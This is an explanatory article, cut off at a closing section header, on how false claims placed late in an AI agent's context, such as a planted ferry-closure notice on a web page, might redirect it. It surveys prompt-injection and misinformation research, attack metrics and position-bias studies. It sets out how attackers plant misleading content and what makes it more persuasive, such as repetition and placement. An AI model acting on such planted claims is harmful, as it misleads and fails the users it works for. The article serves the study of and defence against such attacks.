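# Late-context persuasion: redirecting AI agents with claims placed near the end of what they read

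## What does it mean to redirect an agent by what it reads last?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool may search the web, open a file, query a database or send an email. Much of the text that comes back is written by strangers, such as website owners, email senders and reviewers. Some of them may want the agent to do something other than what its user asked for, and they might use late-context persuasion to achieve this. In late-context persuasion, the agent does most of its task correctly, then reads a confident false statement near the end of its input and changes course.

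It is not obvious that a false claim does more damage near the end of what an agent reads than it would elsewhere. Researchers have studied, mostly in separate experiments, how the order of material affects language models, how models react when someone challenges their answers, and how outsiders hijack agents. "Late" does not mean the same thing in all of these experiments.

### How an agent's context grows

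A language model works only from its training and its context, which is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. An agent is a model inside a program that keeps adding to that context. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes this process as a five-step cycle. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The application runs the tool, since the model cannot. It then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool output, which is the text the tool returned. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

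Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book two places on the Saturday morning ferry to an island. The agent searches for the ferry operator, opens the operator's timetable, and checks the harbour's website to see where foot passengers board. Then it calls the booking tool. Before each action, the model's context contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the traveller's request, its own earlier tool calls and every tool output so far.

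The material in an agent's context stays in a fairly rigid order. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent builds each prompt by adding new material to the end of the previous one, which stays unchanged so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on it. When the agent takes its first action, the user's request is the last thing in the context. As a side effect of this design, each tool call moves the request further from the end, and the latest tool result becomes the last thing the agent reads before its next decision.

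In Anthropic's interface, a tool result must come directly after its tool call, and any other text in the same message must come after the result, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. A developer can therefore add a reminder of the task below the tool output. Without one, outside text is often the last thing the model reads before it acts.

What an agent read last is often near the end of its context, but not always. Contexts have a maximum length, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, so the original order no longer holds. Text near the end also doesn't gain authority from its position. Bolin lists the roles that a piece of input can have as system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority. A rule in the system prompt may be tens of thousands of words above the latest web page and still outrank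 it. The question to test is whether being read last gives text extra influence despite that ranking.

### Instructions and claims

Suppose somebody has tampered with one of the pages the ferry agent reads, adding a false notice that the route has closed. The notice is written for passengers in general, doesn't mention agents, and contains no instructions.

Most research on attacks of this kind concerns indirect prompt injection, which is slightly different. The attacker puts instructions in material that the agent reads, not in the user's request. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the user is the adversary, whereas here the user is trustworthy and the adversarial instructions are in a web page, email, document or tool result. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise describes a third party, neither the user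 nor the AI, misleading the model with malicious instructions. OpenAI has since compared the most effective attacks to social engineering, which con artists use to manipulate people.

Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on the sentence's wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the instruction as content and not obey it, but if the user told the agent to do whatever the document says, sending the report is part of the job.

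The ferry notice is a counterclaim, a statement that contradicts something the model has already read or concluded. It tells the agent that the timetable is false, whereas an instruction would tell the agent what to do. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers do not need instructions, because they can supply biased, misleading or false information and let the agent draw the conclusion. Schlichtkrull classifies attacks by whether they come from the user or from outside material and by whether they use instructions or data, and calls the use of data in outside material an "attack by content". Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, make a similar distinction by listing misinformation and indirect prompt injection separately among the six attacks they train agents to resist.

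Planted instructions and false claims are worth distinguishing because a rule that guards against the first helps much less with the second. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) states the rule: outside content may provide information and guidance for the task, but instructions inside it cannot on their own authorise a departure from what the user asked. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would ignore a command planted in the timetable. The closure notice, however, is the kind of information an agent ought to take from outside. If the route really had closed, the agent would be wrong to pay for the tickets. To resist the false notice, it has to work out that the notice is false, or at least that a single unconfirmed notice is not enough to act on.

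In practice, the line between instructions and claims is blurred. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) disputes the common picture of injection as instructions hidden in data, arguing that instructions may appear anywhere in an agent's working material, since messages from third parties, stored memories and reusable skills are all meant to guide its behaviour. A claim can also act as an instruction, since "the route has closed" leaves little doubt about what a sensible agent should do next. Still, an experimenter can control whether the planted text is worded as a command or a claim. Most of the experiments on agents use commands, and showing that agents obey planted commands does not yet show that they believe planted falsehoods.

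### What the attacker can and cannot change

Researchers state in advance what they allow an attacker to do, and call this the threat model. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, let the attacker edit content in the agent's surroundings, but not the user's instruction, the system prompt or the model's parameters. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, make nearly the same assumptions and add that the attacker cannot alter how the tools work. They write a run of the agent as a sequence

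(q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T),

where q is the user's request, a₁ is the agent's first action, o₁ is the text that comes back from it, and so on up to the last step T. In these terms the attacker can change part of one or more of the o's. Everything else in the sequence the attacker can influence only through them.

In the ferry example, an attacker has put a false notice on a page but cannot change the traveller's request or the booking program. The attacker therefore does not fully control how late the agent reads the notice. They may be able to choose where it goes on the page, but the agent chooses whether and when to open that page.

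Chang and colleagues note that a system may trust email from inside an organisation but not from outside, so a malicious insider gets past restrictions that would stop a stranger. The ferry notice involves no such insider.

### Three meanings of "late"

*End-of-source placement* puts the text at the end of one document or tool output. For example, the agent opens the timetable early in its task, and the closure notice is at the bottom of the page, below the sailing times. To test the effect of placement, an experimenter moves the same notice to the top or middle of the page and changes nothing else. Guo and colleagues make the same comparison with injected instructions, placing them at the start, middle and end of each source.

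*Late-step placement* means that the agent first meets the text late in the task. The timetable and search results are clean, and the notice appears only on the harbour's website, which the agent opens just before it pays. The notice may well be the first line there. By then the agent has gathered several pieces of evidence that the ferry is running, and has perhaps settled on a particular sailing.

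In *final-turn placement*, the text is in the last message before the model answers. For example, an agent has finished its checks and is about to tell the traveller which boat to take when it receives a message containing only the closure notice. That message could be the output of a last tool call, which would also put the notice late in the task. In most research on final turns, however, the message comes from a user in an ordinary conversation, as if the traveller had seen the false notice and written back that the route has closed.

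A notice at the end of one source can be much further from the end of the context than a notice at the start of another. Say the agent makes ten tool calls and each returns 2,000 tokens (word fragments used to measure text length). When the agent makes its final decision, a notice at the end of the first output has at least 18,000 tokens after it, compared with fewer than 2,000 for a notice at the top of the tenth.

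A result about one kind of lateness may not hold for another. Mou and colleagues separately varied the step at which an agent first met an injection and the injection's position within a tool's output, and the two effects ran in opposite directions. Changing the step also changes more than position, because an agent that meets a claim at step nine has read more, done more and come closer to finishing than one that meets it at step two. Any of these differences could make the agent easier or harder to mislead.

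Conversations also make it harder to isolate the effect of order. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then confronted each model with a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, the conflicting answer arrived as a follow-up message from the user. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single message and had to pick the better one. The follow-up differs from the side-by-side version in at least three ways: the challenge comes later, it comes from the user, and the model has already given its own answer in the conversation. A model might defer to the user's authority regardless of order.

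An agent reading a web page is in a different situation because the page is not its user. Anthropic puts tool results in messages with the user role, but it labels them as tool results and trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions inside them. A finding that models back down when users challenge them is therefore a reason to test agents with late tool outputs, but it does not replace that test.

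### Counting a redirection

The false notice could redirect the ferry agent in several ways. The agent might wrongly tell the traveller that no boats are running. It might change its action, either by booking a flight or by using the same booking tool for a different route. Or it might abandon the task and make no booking. If the agent checks a second source, finds that the ferry is running and books it, the notice has delayed the agent but not redirected it.

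Published experiments rarely count all three. Mou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent takes an unintended or unsafe action with a tool, which they check by inspecting the state of the simulated environment at the end of the run. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, counts a success only when the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in what the agent passes to a tool that can act. Under either rule, an agent that only told the traveller there was no ferry would count as having resisted the attack. Schlichtkrull instead counts how often an agent passes false information on to its user, so the wrong answer is the only harm involved.

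Checking whether the agent completed the user's task also doesn't show whether an attack worked. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim to disrupt the original task from attacks that aim to preserve it, and an agent can book the right ferry and still do what the attacker wants. An attack can also fail to achieve its aim but spoil the user's task. Mou and colleagues therefore report a completion rate for the user's own task. For GPT-4.1, it was 78.6% with no attack and ranged from 78.1% down to 41.3% under their six types of attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 82.8% and never fell below 80%. The rates without an attack are needed for comparison because agents sometimes fail with nobody interfering. An experimenter who never ran the ferry task without the notice could mistake an ordinary failure for persuasion.

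The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so it depends on the attacker's goal. If a rival operator planted the closure notice to win bookings for its own boat, the attack counts as a failure when the agent gives up, even though the traveller still stays at home.

The *conditional attack success rate* is the same share, counted only over trials in which the agent read the injected text. When an attack can succeed only if the agent reads the text, the two rates have a simple relation:

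attack success rate = share of trials in which the agent read the text × conditional attack success rate.

Rashidi's experiment on a small model, GPT-4o-mini, illustrates the difference. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%) when the injection was in the output of the first tool, and in 4 of 20 (20%) when it was in the output of the second. Most of this drop occurred because the agent often finished its task without calling the second tool, so it never saw the injected text. It reached the text in 18 trials in the first case and only 7 in the second. Among those trials, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 (67%) and 4 of 7 (57%). Seven trials are far too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

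The unconditional rate is the better measure of how often attacks will harm an agent in use, because an attack the agent never reads does no damage. The conditional rate is a better guide to whether late text persuades more, but the trials in which an agent reaches a late step are not a random sample. In Rashidi's experiment, all four successes at the second tool came from tasks in which that tool returned something the agent needed in order to finish. Comparing early and late steps can therefore mean comparing different kinds of task, even after excluding trials in which the agent never read the attack.

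## Why might a model give extra weight to the end of its context?

Claude, Llama and GPT-4 are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Many models use the beginning and end of a text better than the middle, although a transformer can in principle use any token in its context equally easily. *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, from MIT News, gives the example of a lawyer using a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages. Several parts of a model's design and training contribute to this pattern, some favouring the beginning of the text and others the end.

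### Attention, masks and positional encoding

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. Suppose the ferry agent has read the timetable and the harbour's website and is about to write its next word. The model scores each token in the context by how relevant it looks. The softmax function turns these scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so every share is positive and the shares add up to 1. The model then averages the information attached to the tokens, weighted by their shares, and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process.

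A causal mask restricts this exchange so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes the harbour's website, it can use what it has already computed about the timetable, but it processed the timetable without access to the website. The timetable can therefore influence the next word both directly and through the website's tokens, which contain some information from the timetable. Each extra layer adds more indirect routes like this, so the mask by itself favours the start of the context.

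Positional encoding, which represents where tokens are in relation to each other, tends to favour the end of the context, where tokens are nearest to the word the model is about to write. One scheme, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Another popular scheme, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on its position. This can also make distant tokens count for less, though usually much more gently.

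### A worked example of a positional bonus

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Two passages look equally relevant to a model, so both get the attention score s. The later passage also gets a bonus b before the softmax because it is nearer the end. If the model attends to nothing else, the later passage's share of attention is

e^(s+b) / (e^s + e^(s+b)) = e^b / (1 + e^b).

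The share is 50% with no bonus, 62% at b = 0.5 and 73% at b = 1. Under an ALiBi-style penalty, the bonus is the penalty per token times the number of tokens between the passages, so a penalty of 0.01 and a gap of 100 tokens give b = 1.

Relevance can cancel the bonus. If the earlier passage scores one point higher on content, a bonus of 1 only makes the two passages equal. The bonus also adds less to the later passage's share when there is more to read. Among 20 equally relevant passages, a bonus of 1 raises the last one's share from 5% to about 12.5%.

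A 73% share of attention does not mean that the model is 73% likely to believe the later passage. The share comes from one attention calculation, and the model combines the results of many across all its layers. The share also only sets how much weight the passage's information gets, and that information can count against the passage. The ferry agent's model might attend closely to the closure notice because it conflicts with the timetable, and then check another source. The probability of each possible next word comes from a separate softmax after the last layer, and it depends on the model's training as well as on what it has just read.

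### How the effects add up over many layers

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how the mask and the encoding interact in a deep network. They treated the mask as a set of one-way links between tokens and added up all the routes by which information can travel from an earlier token to a later one. For a network with a causal mask and no positional encoding, they proved that the first token's share of the total approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text.

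A distance penalty of m per token works against this. After t layers, the weight on a token x places back is, up to a constant factor,

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx).

The first term is the number of ways to cover a distance of x in one hop per layer, including hops of zero length. It grows with distance while the second term shrinks, so the weight peaks about t / (e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 18 tokens back when t = 12 and about 37 when t = 24. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards the end of the context, and more layers move it towards the start.

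Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the right label among eight items, with the answer equally likely to be in any position. They compared accuracy on matched sequences that differed in the position of the correct answer. Deeper networks had a stronger preference for early positions under every type of positional encoding tested. ALiBi-style penalties and rotary encoding both shifted some of that preference towards recent items, but the penalties had a much larger effect.

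Their theory leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's result to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. A token near the end can therefore carry its own information up through the layers without earlier tokens diluting it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) added these connections to the calculation and compared its predictions with measurements from ten trained open models, ranging from 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. The researchers estimated each token's influence from how sensitive the model's prediction was to small changes in that token. The measured influence profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average gap between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09 with residual connections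 and 0.62 without them.

This is good evidence that architecture affects which tokens influence the output, but the main tests used inputs of 256 tokens and the longer tests used 2,048. Ten tool outputs of 2,000 tokens each would total about ten times as many tokens as the longer inputs. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave open how the influence profile relates to a model's success at finding information.

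*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, the input's influence on the final position was high at the start, low in the middle and high at the very end. Removing rotary position encoding made almost no difference. Chowdhury attributes the early peak to the causal mask and the late one to residual connections. This is consistent with the finding that position encoding can favour recent text in a trained model, because random weights have not yet learned to use position.

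In Chowdhury's theory, the late peak is a spike on only the final token, not the whole last passage. In a chat model, that token is usually part of the formatting that opens the model's reply, so a closure notice just above it would not receive the spike. Text between the two ends still has some influence through routes that skip some layers and mix information across tokens in others. Chowdhury also reports smaller U-shapes within stretches of text separated by boundaries such as document breaks. These could matter for claims placed at the end of a source, but the experiment measured influence and did not test persuasion.

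### From influence to accuracy

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from an older study, *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and 20 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They varied that passage's position from first to last, keeping the question and the other passages the same, and repeated this for 2,655 questions. They also tried 10 and 30 passages. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage with the answer was at the beginning or end.

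GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20% when the answer moved to the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. Models performed almost identically to their longer-context versions on inputs that fitted both, so a longer window did not by itself help a model use the middle. But in a simpler test, where models had to look up a random code in a long list, Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the code appeared.

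A U-shaped curve is weak evidence for late-context persuasion, because it shows an advantage for the beginning as well as the end. The experiment also tested whether models could find a true answer, with no passage supporting a false one. A model that often overlooks the middle of its context might still judge two conflicting claims on their merits once it notices both.

*Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of the curve in attention. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, which covers ten open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families. Yi and colleagues measured the attention from the words of a question to each document in the context. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, a pattern the researchers call an attention basin.

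The basin disappeared when they merged the documents into one block by removing punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that models respond to the edges of a structured set of documents, not simply to the edges of the text. An agent's tool outputs usually have clear boundaries, so they might form such a set, but the study did not test agents.

Yi and colleagues retrieved five documents for each question and varied their order to see whether it affected the answers. Both sets of questions required the model to combine facts from several documents. The table shows average accuracy over the ten models.

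| Order of the five documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Most relevant where the model pays most attention | 44.72% | 34.72% |

Putting the most relevant document last worked better than putting it first, by 0.92 percentage points on one set and 1.65 on the other. Eight of the ten models showed this advantage on each set. InternLM3 did better with the document first on both sets, by 2 points or more. This is some evidence that models favor the end of their context, but the effect is small and varies between models. The question came directly after the documents, so the last document was also nearest the question.

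Ordering the documents to match each model's attention profile gave the best averages, about 2 points above random order. In a separate test with two relevant documents and one irrelevant one, models were also more accurate when the order gave the relevant documents the most attention. This is consistent with attention driving accuracy, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because reordering the documents also changes what the model has read by the time it processes each one.

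Yi and colleagues could not test their method on closed models, whose interfaces generally do not reveal attention. Researchers can still vary the order of the input and observe the output, and the results of two studies do not fit well with a simple preference for recent text. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), models had to pick out a turn in a dialogue, and the correct turns were spread almost evenly from the third to the eighth. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the third turn 82% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 62% and Llama 3.3 70B 60%. They almost never chose the sixth turn or later. In *AMEL* (2026), earlier messages that leaned one way influenced a model's later judgments, but it made little difference whether those messages came at the start of the conversation, at the end or throughout.

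None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and their tasks differ too much to combine the results into one curve. The results do not justify assuming either that a current long-context model favours the end of its context or that its developers have removed the bias. A bias in older models is a reason to test newer ones, with contexts as long as the agent will handle.

### Three explanations that are easily confused

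A model might favor late text because of its architecture, patterns in its training data, or training to answer the latest message. These causes can act together, but they have different implications for the false closure notice.

The architectural explanation has the most direct support, because Chowdhury found the U-shape in untrained networks. If architecture were the whole cause, position would matter in much the same way whether the last text was a user's message or a web page. However, the architectural explanation also predicts an advantage for early text, and training can change the balance between early and late text. Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a similar view mathematically in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*. In their analysis, training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while residual connections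 provide a separate route for influence that can appear as a recency effect.

A model can also learn to favour recent text because recent text was useful in training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 words. The models tended to start from the beginning when the task was to recall the whole list, and favoured the end when they had to recall only the last few words. Training on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in the GPT-2 models. The Llama model recalled almost everything, though it tended to begin its answers with words from either end of the list.

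Because the researchers controlled the training task, this is strong evidence that what a model has to retrieve during training can create a recency bias. It doesn't show how often relying on recent information helps with ordinary training text, or how large the effect is in a much bigger model. Wu and colleagues found something similar in their small networks, where a U-shape appeared when the training answers were always at the first or last position, but not when they were spread evenly.

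Results from existing models also suggest that recency depends on training. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) found an advantage for early items in every model tested, but for late items in only some. Two versions of the Pythia models, trained differently, gave different results for late items. Training can also remove a positional preference. In *CC-Mediation*, three models trained further on the task spread their choices over the dialogue almost exactly as the correct answers were spread. If the ferry agent's preference came from its training data, it might vary with the task. An agent that had learned to treat later notices as corrections to earlier ones could be especially easy to mislead about a timetable, even if it showed no recency bias when looking up names in a list.

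The remaining explanation is chat training, in which developers teach a model to respond to a user's requests. A user who asks for a morning ferry and then says "make it the afternoon" expects the model to follow the later message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule that an instruction in a later message replaces a conflicting earlier one at the same level of authority. The rule does not extend to tool outputs, which have no authority by default. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

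Chat training does not seem necessary for a U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues compared MPT-30B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Both versions had a U-shape, and tuning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 percentage points to about 4. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of its input, with or without further training. These results are about finding facts in documents, though. A model could handle documents evenly and give too much weight to whatever its user said last.

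*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Han, Jang and colleagues took questions that a model could answer correctly without help, then showed it a paragraph supporting a wrong answer. They put the paragraph in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message attributed to the assistant, and measured how often the model switched to the paragraph's answer.

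All six instruction-tuned models were misled more often by a separate user message than by a single combined one. For most, the difference was between 5 and 8 percentage points, but for Mistral 7B it averaged 22. Han and colleagues also tested the four open models before instruction tuning, and all four were most susceptible to text attributed to the assistant. After tuning, three of them were most susceptible to text attributed to the user. With longer false passages, the difference between the user and assistant roles usually shrank.

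Instruction tuning therefore changed whose text the models relied on most, which is different from changing how much they relied on the latest text. The study compared roles and message layouts, but it didn't separately vary how late the false paragraph came, and it didn't test tool outputs. If a model gives extra weight to text because it comes from the user, then making the closure notice the last thing the agent reads should add little to its influence, provided the model keeps the website's text separate from the user's.

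## When sources contradict each other, does the last one win?

Before the ferry agent books, it may have read a timetable that lists the Saturday sailing and a notice that says the route is closed. Even if it notices the contradiction, it still has to decide which to believe. Several researchers have given models conflicting material and changed its order. Some found an advantage for whatever came last, while others found one for whatever came first. We can't call either result a bias without knowing how much the order should matter.

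### What order should do

The order in which you read independent pieces of evidence should not affect your conclusion. Under Bayes' rule, you multiply the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

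Say the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 (90%) that the ferry is running. It finds a forum post complaining about a cancelled trip, which is half as likely to appear if the ferry is running as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2. It also finds a recent photo of passengers boarding, with a ratio of 3. If the agent reads the complaint first, the odds go from 9 to 4.5 and then to 13.5. If it reads the photo first, they go from 9 to 27 and then to 13.5. Either way it ends at 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

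The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the ferry is running, neither item makes the other more or less likely. A reworded copy of the complaint breaks this assumption. Its ratio is close to 1 for an agent that has already read the original, because the copy would probably exist whether or not the ferry was running. But order still doesn't matter, because the agent learns almost nothing from whichever version it reads second.

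Order can matter to a perfect reasoner if it stops reading early. After one source, the agent's odds are either 4.5 to 1 (82%) or 27 to 1 (96%), depending on which source it read first, and it might book at one figure and keep searching at the other. A fair test of order therefore has to make sure the model reads every source in both conditions.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied this standard to biology. They built a benchmark of 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cell. For each hypothesis, they gave models up to 16 related experimental results and asked for the probability that it was true. They measured the weight of each result in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that weights could be added instead of multiplied.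 The ferry agent starts at 9.5 decibans, the complaint subtracts 3.0 and the photo adds 4.8, for a total of 11.3.

Earlier results had more influence when the same set of results was presented in different orders. For a version of the open model Qwen3 trained to output a single probability, this primacy bias was 1.01 decibans, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 56%. The same model made a larger error, 4.16 decibans, when combining one supporting result with one opposing result, whose joint weight should equal the sum of their separate weights. Letting Qwen3-based models reason in writing before they answered reduced the primacy bias by about 0.5 decibans.

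Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, also overreacted to evidence, changing its belief by more than the outcomes justified. Overreaction is easy to mistake for recency bias, and only swapping the order of the evidence can distinguish them. A model that doubles the weight of everything it reads will change its belief sharply after reading a closure notice at the end, but it would have changed its belief just as much if the notice had come first, and it finishes with the same belief in either order.

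Some researchers describe the way models learn from their context as approximate Bayesian inference. *LLMs are Bayesian* (2025) takes this view but acknowledges that current models do not match Bayesian predictions exactly. We therefore shouldn't expect the order effect to be zero, and the useful questions are how large it is and whether it favors earlier or later sources.

### When a later source deserves more weight

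Order does matter for some evidence. If the operator published the timetable on Monday and announced on Friday that a storm had damaged the pier, the announcement replaces the timetable for Saturday, so it would be a mistake to give the two equal weight.

Contradictions are common in news because reporters revise their stories. *Conflict Blindness* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2026) mentions a collection of 1.2 million news articles with 4.6 million versions in total. A reader who finds two versions of a story should usually prefer the newer one.

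The date a page was written is what matters, though, and an agent can read pages in any order. The ferry agent might open Friday's announcement before Monday's timetable, so that the last page it reads is out of date. An agent should give a page's date the same weight wherever the page appears in the context, but it may need to check that the date is correct. An experimenter can test for recency bias by swapping the pages while keeping their dates fixed, or by removing the dates.

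### Three answers to one question

The most detailed test of direct contradiction, Kurfalı and Östling's *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025), uses an invented place. They inserted three sentences into about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, each giving a different made-up name as the answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" They then gave models the text, followed by the question. No answer was correct, none had a date, and the models could not have learned any of them in training.

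They tested 1,764 combinations, varying the order of the names, how often each appeared (once, twice or five times), and where the three claims were placed (near the beginning, middle or end of the text, or spread evenly through it). They compared the probabilities that eight open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, gave to the three names. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a name's chances, holding the other features constant.

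Kurfalı and Östling list recency among the models' strong and consistent biases in their abstract, but write in their results that the patterns do not suggest a general recency effect. The layout of the text helps reconcile the two statements. Their main figures for position describe texts in which all three claims come one after another at the beginning, so even the "last" claim has thousands of words after it. The table below shows those figures multiplied by the published adjustments for other layouts. A value of 10 means that the model was ten times as likely to pick the third claim as the first when each appeared once. A value below 1 means that it was more likely to pick the first.

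| Model | All three at the beginning | Spread evenly | Near the end, spaced apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.12 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 5.5 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 7.3 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 5.8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 1.3 |

When the claims are at the beginning of the input, different models favour different ones. When the claims are near the end with some text between them, all eight models favour the last one, although Llama-3.3-70B barely does. The advantage seems to come from being close to the end of the input rather than from being the last of three claims.

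The numbers are rough, and small changes to the test can reverse them. When the three claims came one directly after another at the end, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B favoured the first. The results also depended on how the researchers measured a model's answer. For claims at the beginning, Gemma-2-9B's figure was 0.12 when they used the probabilities it gave to each name. When they let it write an answer and counted the name it chose, the figure was about 51, a strong preference for the last claim. Across the eight models, the two methods gave the same name only 68% of the time on average.

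Results from two small OpenAI models, which the researchers could test only by their written answers, were also mixed. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano both strongly favoured the first claim when the claims were spread evenly. When the claims were spaced apart near the end, GPT-4o-mini favoured the last, but GPT-4.1-nano still favoured the first.

Repetition had a much more consistent effect. In all eight open models, a claim that appeared five times was more likely to win than one that appeared once, by a factor of 2.3 (Llama-3.3-70B) to 63 (Llama-3.1-8B) in the baseline layout.

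Most of the models also failed to mention that the text contradicted itself. On average, 83% of their written answers gave a single name, and only 3% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. In a pilot with 50 texts, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and typically refused to commit to one name, so the researchers did not test them further. The position figures therefore come from models that mostly chose an answer without mentioning the conflict, and they may not apply well to a model that compares its sources.

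Not all newer models compare conflicting sources before answering. In a later study, described in their 2026 talk, Kurfalı and Östling hid conflicting names in collections of real news articles and tested 12 models, including some from the GPT-5 family. The models still overwhelmingly gave just one of the two names when the collections were about 1,000 words long, and they sometimes gave neither at 25,000 words.

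### Two documents and a controversial question

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, used questions that people disagree about, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents arguing for one answer or the other. Naphade removed the documents' sources and dates and put the question before the documents.

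To measure the effect of order, Naphade showed each model two documents, one supporting the answer it had given without any documents and one opposing it. All the models were more likely to keep their original answer when the supporting document came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probability was 3.5% higher than when the supporting document came second.

That is a small primacy effect. A closure notice placed after the timetable would have slightly less influence than one placed before it, which is the opposite of the effect late-context persuasion relies on.

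Repetition also mattered more in a separate test on 200 questions, in which Naphade gave models up to ten documents, all opposing their original answer. The documents were either distinct or reworded copies of a single one. Distinct documents changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer in 62.9% of cases and copies in 69.8%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. A Bayesian reader would have learned almost nothing from the copies after the first. But distinct documents worked better for Llama when there were only one or two, and copies lost some of their advantage when the model had already seen a document on each side.

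When Naphade asked the models whether the documents conflicted, they identified the conflict about 90% of the time. This test used different models and materials from the one with invented names, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that a model may be able to spot a contradiction when asked about it, but not mention it when asked only for an answer.

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) found the U-shaped curve in fact-checking too, with accuracy generally highest when the evidence was at the start or end. They gave five open models factual claims to check and put the relevant evidence at one of 11 positions in texts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The rest of each text was an unrelated Wikipedia article about llamas.

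On one of the three sets of claims, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 69% to 75% with the evidence at the very start of the text, 52% to 63% with it in the middle, and 67% to 76% with it at the very end, depending on the text's length. The model scored 62% from the claim alone, so badly placed evidence could be worse than none. Qwen3-32B was much less sensitive to position. But as in the earlier question-answering experiments, nothing else in the text contradicted the evidence.

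### Debates between models

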